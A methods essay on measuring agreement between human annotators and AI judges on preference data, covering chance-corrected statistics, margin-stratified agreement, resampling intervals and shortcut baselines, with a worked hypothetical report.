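*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts per pair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. The last column below is calculated using a floor of 25% in the first row and 50% in the others.

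| Source | Judgment | Raw agreement | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Summaries, researchers and labelers | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries, between labelers | 72% | 0.44 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to instructions, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
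| *Safe RLHF* | One overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% | 0.72 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 0.12 |
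| Zhu and colleagues | Graphic design | 57.6% | 0.15 |

Reported agreement shows no clear trend over time and seems to depend more on the subject than on the year. Within the research-report dataset alone, the published kappas imply about 75% agreement on law and regulation and 67% on the arts.

A confidence interval for any of these figures should come from resampling prompts. The researcher samples with replacement as many prompts as the dataset contains, keeps every comparison for each prompt drawn, and recomputes agreement. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Findeis and colleagues use 10,000 resamples and Zhao and colleagues use 2,000, but both resample individual pairs instead of whole prompts.

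Resampling can't give a useful confidence interval when raters never disagree. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators agreed on all 100 pairs with missing evidence, so every resample also gives 100% agreement and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues use for judge results near 0% or 100%, would run from 96.3% to 100% for these annotators.

The main weakness of raw agreement is that it averages over easy and hard pairs. In the 2020 summarization study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

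### Agreement by margin

Margin-stratified agreement separates these cases. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a source for the margin, such as raters' stated strengths, a panel's votes, the gap between two reward model scores, or a difference that the researchers built into the pair.
2. Set the boundaries of the bands before computing agreement, so that nobody can pick the ones that flatter a judge.
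3. For each band, report the number of pairs, the share with ties, and raw agreement on the rest with an interval.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried response time as an easily collected measure of preference strength on MultiPref, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference between the options is large. It performed poorly. They suggest this was because annotators' times also included filling in ratings and justifications.

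*Llama 2* (2023) contains the best-known table of this kind, which groups reward model accuracy by the annotators' ratings, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Accuracy was highest for pairs rated "significantly better" and fell gradually as the responses became more similar.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* has a newer table, which groups pairs of arguments by the gap in their Bradley-Terry strengths.

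| | All pairs | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge and human majority | 72.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Two people | 56.0% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |

The strengths came from the AI judge's own earlier comparisons. People agree with each other as often when the gap in strength is small as when it is large, so the gap doesn't measure how obvious a difference is to people. The bands instead sort the pairs by the judge's opinion, and even the judge's agreement with people rises by only four points as the gap grows.

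Results from small bands can also mislead. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, groups pairs by the votes of three AI judges. The judges' label matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs when they voted 3–0 and 57.9% when they voted 2–1. The study sampled 50 pairs of each kind, but people reached a consensus on only some of them, and the percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points.

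### Who supplies the margin

Reporting agreement by margin band is circular when the margin comes from the same raters being compared. Suppose two raters ignore the responses and each label every pair by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. A researcher averages their two labels and calls the margin large if the average is at least 2 in size. Both labels must then have the same sign, so agreement in the large band is 100%, and the raters appear to be excellent on clear pairs although their labels are random. This band contains a third of the pairs, and agreement on the other two thirds is 25%.

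Grouping pairs by only one of the compared raters' margins, as *Llama 2* does, is less harmful, because raters who chose at random would still agree on half the pairs in every band. But the top band then includes pairs to which that rater mistakenly gave a large margin, so it tends to understate agreement on pairs where the difference really is large.

A subtler problem is that grouping pairs by panel vote fixes the human baseline in advance. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict designers' choices and grouped its accuracy by how the five designers had voted. On pairs with a 3–2 vote, the model matched the majority 60.2% of the time. They compare this with 60.0% for a single designer and conclude that the model is as accurate as a randomly chosen person on these pairs. But in any 3–2 vote, three of the five people are in the majority, so the human figure would be 60% even if all five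 had flipped coins.

Comparing each designer with the other four fixes this only if the researcher also sets the bands using just those four votes. The researcher can then check how often the fifth designer sides with the majority of the four. If the bands still use all five votes, removing someone from the majority of a 3–2 split leaves a 2–2 tie, worth half credit, and removing someone from the minority leaves a 3–1 vote against them. The human figure is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 30%, which again follows from the arithmetic alone.

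The general remedy is to take the margin from a third rater whose choices aren't part of the comparison, or from a score that neither rater influenced. A reward model trained on other data can supply such a score, but it may share a bias with the judge. If both favour long answers, the pairs with the biggest length differences will move into the top band and the judge will look good there.

Zhao and colleagues construct the differences between responses themselves, so they don't need a rater, but people may not notice a constructed difference. In one set, one response in each pair was somewhat more specific, and both annotators preferred it on only 1 of 100 pairs.

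### Comparing datasets with different mixes

Bands also allow a fairer comparison between datasets. Suppose dataset P contains mostly close pairs and dataset Q mostly easy ones.

| Margin | Share of P | Agreement, P | Share of Q | Agreement, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 60% | 56% | 20% | 52% |
| Clear | 30% | 72% | 30% | 68% |
| Large | 10% | 92% | 50% | 90% |
| Overall | 100% | 64.4% | 100% | 75.8% |
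| Overall, each band weighted one third | | 73.3% | | 70.0% |

Q has higher overall agreement, but P's raters agree more often in every band. Giving the bands the same weights in both datasets puts P ahead. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

The bands must mean the same thing in both datasets, so one source should supply all the margins. Stated strengths from two groups of annotators aren't comparable if one group hedges more. Reweighting also magnifies the noise in small bands. If P has 500 pairs, only 50 have a large margin, so the 92% figure for that band has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

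### Human agreement as a yardstick

The research-report study treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Its model reached 65.7%, and the study attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

That follows only if every pair is either obvious to all experts or a coin flip. If the experts instead lean equally strongly on every pair, about 83% of them favour the same report in each pair, and a predictor that always picks that report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The model could therefore be 6 points from the limit, or as many as 26 if the test labels are majority votes. Three labels per pair can't distinguish these cases, because the share of unanimous votes follows directly from raw agreement.

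In the 2020 summarization study, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This suggests that some pairs were difficult but labelers still tended to pick the better summary, since a majority vote wouldn't help if every pair were either obvious or so close that labelers chose at random.

A more common mistake is to compare a judge's labels with a majority vote but people's labels with one another's. Suppose again that, on every pair, 80% of people prefer the same response. Two people then agree 68% of the time, but a judge that behaves exactly like another person matches the majority of three people 74% of the time. The judge seems to outperform people because a majority's choice varies less than an individual's.

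*What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares AI judges with the average rating of two experts, warns readers against this conclusion. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports two figures with the same mismatch. Three people who compared pairs of responses for dementia caregiving had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among themselves, while the AI judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 with their majority label. The second figure would probably be higher even if the judge were no better than a fourth person.

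*STATe-of-Thoughts* compares how often the judge agreed with the majority (72.0%) with how often two people agreed with each other (56.0%). It also reports that 65.2% of people sided with the majority on average, a figure that favours the people because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The judge's rate is still higher, so its advantage is probably real, though smaller than the first comparison suggests.

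*HREF* (2024) measures agreement for people and judges in the same way, using four human labels per comparison and leaving out one annotator at a time. People scored 67.0%, and the best judge setup, based on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 67.4%. The human figure ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories, so a judge's score should be compared with the human figure for the same kind of task.

The human agreement rate used for comparison should also come from the same pairs as the judges' scores. *RMB* tested AI judges on a "golden set" of pairs on which all three annotators agreed, and the judges' agreement with the annotators ranged from 76% to 98%. Comparing those scores with the annotators' 70% and 86% agreement on all pairs would make the judges look better than they are, since human agreement on the golden set is 100% by construction.

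*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares judges with people using a chance-corrected statistic. It first drops judges whose scores correlate poorly with people's, which leaves 36 of 54. It then measures how many standard deviations each judge's Cohen's kappa is from the human average. The judge gpt-oss-120b has a kappa of 0.756, which is 0.85 standard deviations below the average, and the study classes it as human-like. This comparison is more informative than calling 0.756 "substantial", but the standard is looser when people differ more among themselves, because the standard deviation is larger.

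### Shuffled baselines

A permutation baseline estimates chance agreement by simulation. The researcher shuffles one rater's labels across the pairs, recomputes agreement, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The average over all possible shuffles is exactly the p_e in Cohen's kappa, so it depends on storage order in the same way. For example, shuffling an answer key that contains only As leaves agreement unchanged.

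If each of one rater's choices is reversed or kept according to a coin flip, expected agreement is 50% regardless of how the file stores the responses. Findeis and colleagues do the equivalent with a binomial test of whether true agreement could be 50% or less. They also use a stricter significance threshold because they test many traits at once.

Shuffling is more useful when the researcher wants to discount a specific source of agreement. In the earlier model-coded table, two raters agreed on 80 of 100 pairs and each chose model X on 85. Coin flips give an average agreement of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so 80% is six standard deviations above chance. Shuffling the names of the winning models gives an average of 74.5% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so 80% is only about two standard deviations above that average. The raters clearly prefer the same texts, but the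 evidence that they agree on which prompts Y wins is much weaker. With several models or topics, shuffling within each one discounts the agreement that comes from the model or topic alone.

A baseline also helps with unfamiliar measures. *STATe-of-Thoughts* removes one person at a time and reports that in 84.1% of comparisons, the judge agrees with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person does. If each comparison concerns a single pair, a judge that flips coins would make the same choice as the removed person half the time. Those draws count in the judge's favour, so it would score roughly 70% or more in total.

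### Ranking several responses

When raters rank more than two responses, Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of response pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Without ties, τ equals 2p_o − 1, which is kappa with p_e fixed at one half. The order in which the responses are stored does not affect it.

Zhu and colleagues found that average τ ranged from 0.103 for colour harmony to 0.224 for whether the design rendered the requested text correctly. For comparison, they drew samples of four items and five raters from three other datasets. Average τ was 0.144 for sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for photo-style images. These comparisons convey scale better than Landis and Koch's labels, but they depend on the choice of items. The value for images covers only the four strongest generators, and including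 weak ones would probably have raised it.

Zhu and colleagues also report the average share of designers in the majority, which was 0.723 for colour harmony. Five raters choosing at random would average 0.6875, so colour harmony is less than 4 points above chance. The paper lists the random value as 0.625, which is the probability of a 3–2 vote and makes the gap look like nearly 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues count cycles in majority votes, but the same count can test whether a single rater is consistent. A rater who flipped a coin for each of the six pairs among four images would contradict themselves on 62.5% of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes form a consistent ranking. Zhu and colleagues found no such contradictions in their released data. That may not show how consistent the designers were, because the designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled.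 Using this check requires saving the raw choices.

### The case for a chance-corrected headline

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to any raw agreement figure and treating the corrected number as the main result. They worry that readers take 85% for near-perfect agreement, when on MT-Bench it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. About half of that gap comes from including ties in one figure but not the other. Their protocol also requires swapping the responses, repeating the evaluation at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. They also acknowledge that people might discard useful judges because kappa looks low.

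For a two-way choice in random order, practitioners can prevent the misreading by writing, "The judge matched people on 85% of pairs, and guessing would match 50%." The corresponding kappa of 0.70 contains the same information, but readers may look up a verbal label for it that has little to do with preferences.

The sentence would be wrong for skewed labels with a fixed meaning. When both raters say "no" 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 85% is barely better, so Norman and colleagues' recommendation is sound. The same applies to whether raters call a tie.

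Neither headline figure shows whether a judge is following a shortcut. For MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues measured how well the rule "pick the more verbose response" predicts each annotator's preferences. The scores ranged from 0.30 for one human expert to 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Each score is 2p_o − 1 multiplied by a relevance weight of at most 1, so the rule matched that expert on at least 65% of the pairs where it applied, and GPT-4 Turbo on at least 69%. If the responses were in random order, a judge that considered only length would therefore have a kappa of at least 0.30 on those pairs.

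The judge that always picks model X would also score well, with a position-coded kappa of about 0.70 in the earlier example. A more direct test is to report the shortcut's agreement next to the judge's, along with the judge's agreement on pairs where the shortcut fails. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response scores 0% on pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

Any agreement figure needs a confidence interval, but Norman and colleagues give only single values. On MT-Bench, 16 of their 21 judges have an exact match between 0.828 and 0.851. If the 2,391 comparisons were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But the comparisons come from only 80 questions, about 30 per question, and even a correlation of 0.05 between comparisons on the same question would widen the margin to 2.2 points. Two judges that saw the same pairs can be compared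 more precisely by resampling the questions and recomputing the difference between their scores each time.

### A worked report

The following hypothetical report compares an AI judge with a person. The dataset has 400 prompts with three pairs each, and every pair has one response from model X and one from model Y. The software randomises the order of the responses separately for each rater and for the stored file. The judge also rates every pair in the reverse order, but that second run is used only to calculate the flip rate.

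Direction comes before the tie decision here because the developer plans to train on the labels. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces preferences to a chosen and a rejected response for training.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Ties | Person 15%, judge 10%; at least one of them on 240 of 1,200 pairs |
| Agreement on direction | 720 of the other 960 pairs, or 75% (95% interval 72–78%, resampled by prompt); guessing gives 50% |
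| Agreement on whether to call a tie | 85%; p_e 0.78, kappa 0.32 |
| Human yardstick | On pairs that all three raters decided, a second person matched the first on 73% and the judge did on 76% |
| Flip rate | 12%; the judge chose the first response both times on 9% of pairs and the second on 3% |
| Kappa for direction, position coding | 0.50; p_e 0.50 |
| Kappa for direction, model coding | 0.38; p_e 0.60 |
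| Shortcuts | Always choosing the longer response matches the person on 66% of decided pairs; always choosing X matches on 70% |
| Pairs where the person chose the shorter response | Judge agreed on 169 of 326, or 52% |
| Pairs where the person chose Y | Judge agreed on 144 of 288, or 50% |

A third person, whose choices don't enter any of these figures, supplied the margins.

| Margin | Pairs | Pairs with a tie | Agreement on the rest | 95% interval |
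|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 670 | 190 | 300 of 480, or 62.5% | 58–67% |
| Clear | 365 | 45 | 264 of 320, or 82.5% | 78–86% |
| Large | 165 | 5 | 156 of 160, or 97.5% | 94–99% |

The judge rarely misses a large difference, and it disagrees with the person mostly on pairs with a slight margin. It agrees with the person about as often as another person does.

The shortcut rows warrant more caution. The judge's 75% is only five points above the score for always choosing X. The judge has some ability to recognise Y's better responses, since it matches 50% of the person's Y verdicts. It picks Y on a quarter of the decided pairs, so unrelated choices would match only 25%. But it gives X a win rate of 75%, compared with the person's 70%, so a developer using it to compare the two models would overstate X's lead.

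Each kappa appears with its coding and p_e so that readers can check it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* shows why this is useful. It reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 for the same 400 pairs and three raters. With the nominal distance and no missing labels, the two would differ by less than 0.001, so the alpha probably uses a different distance.
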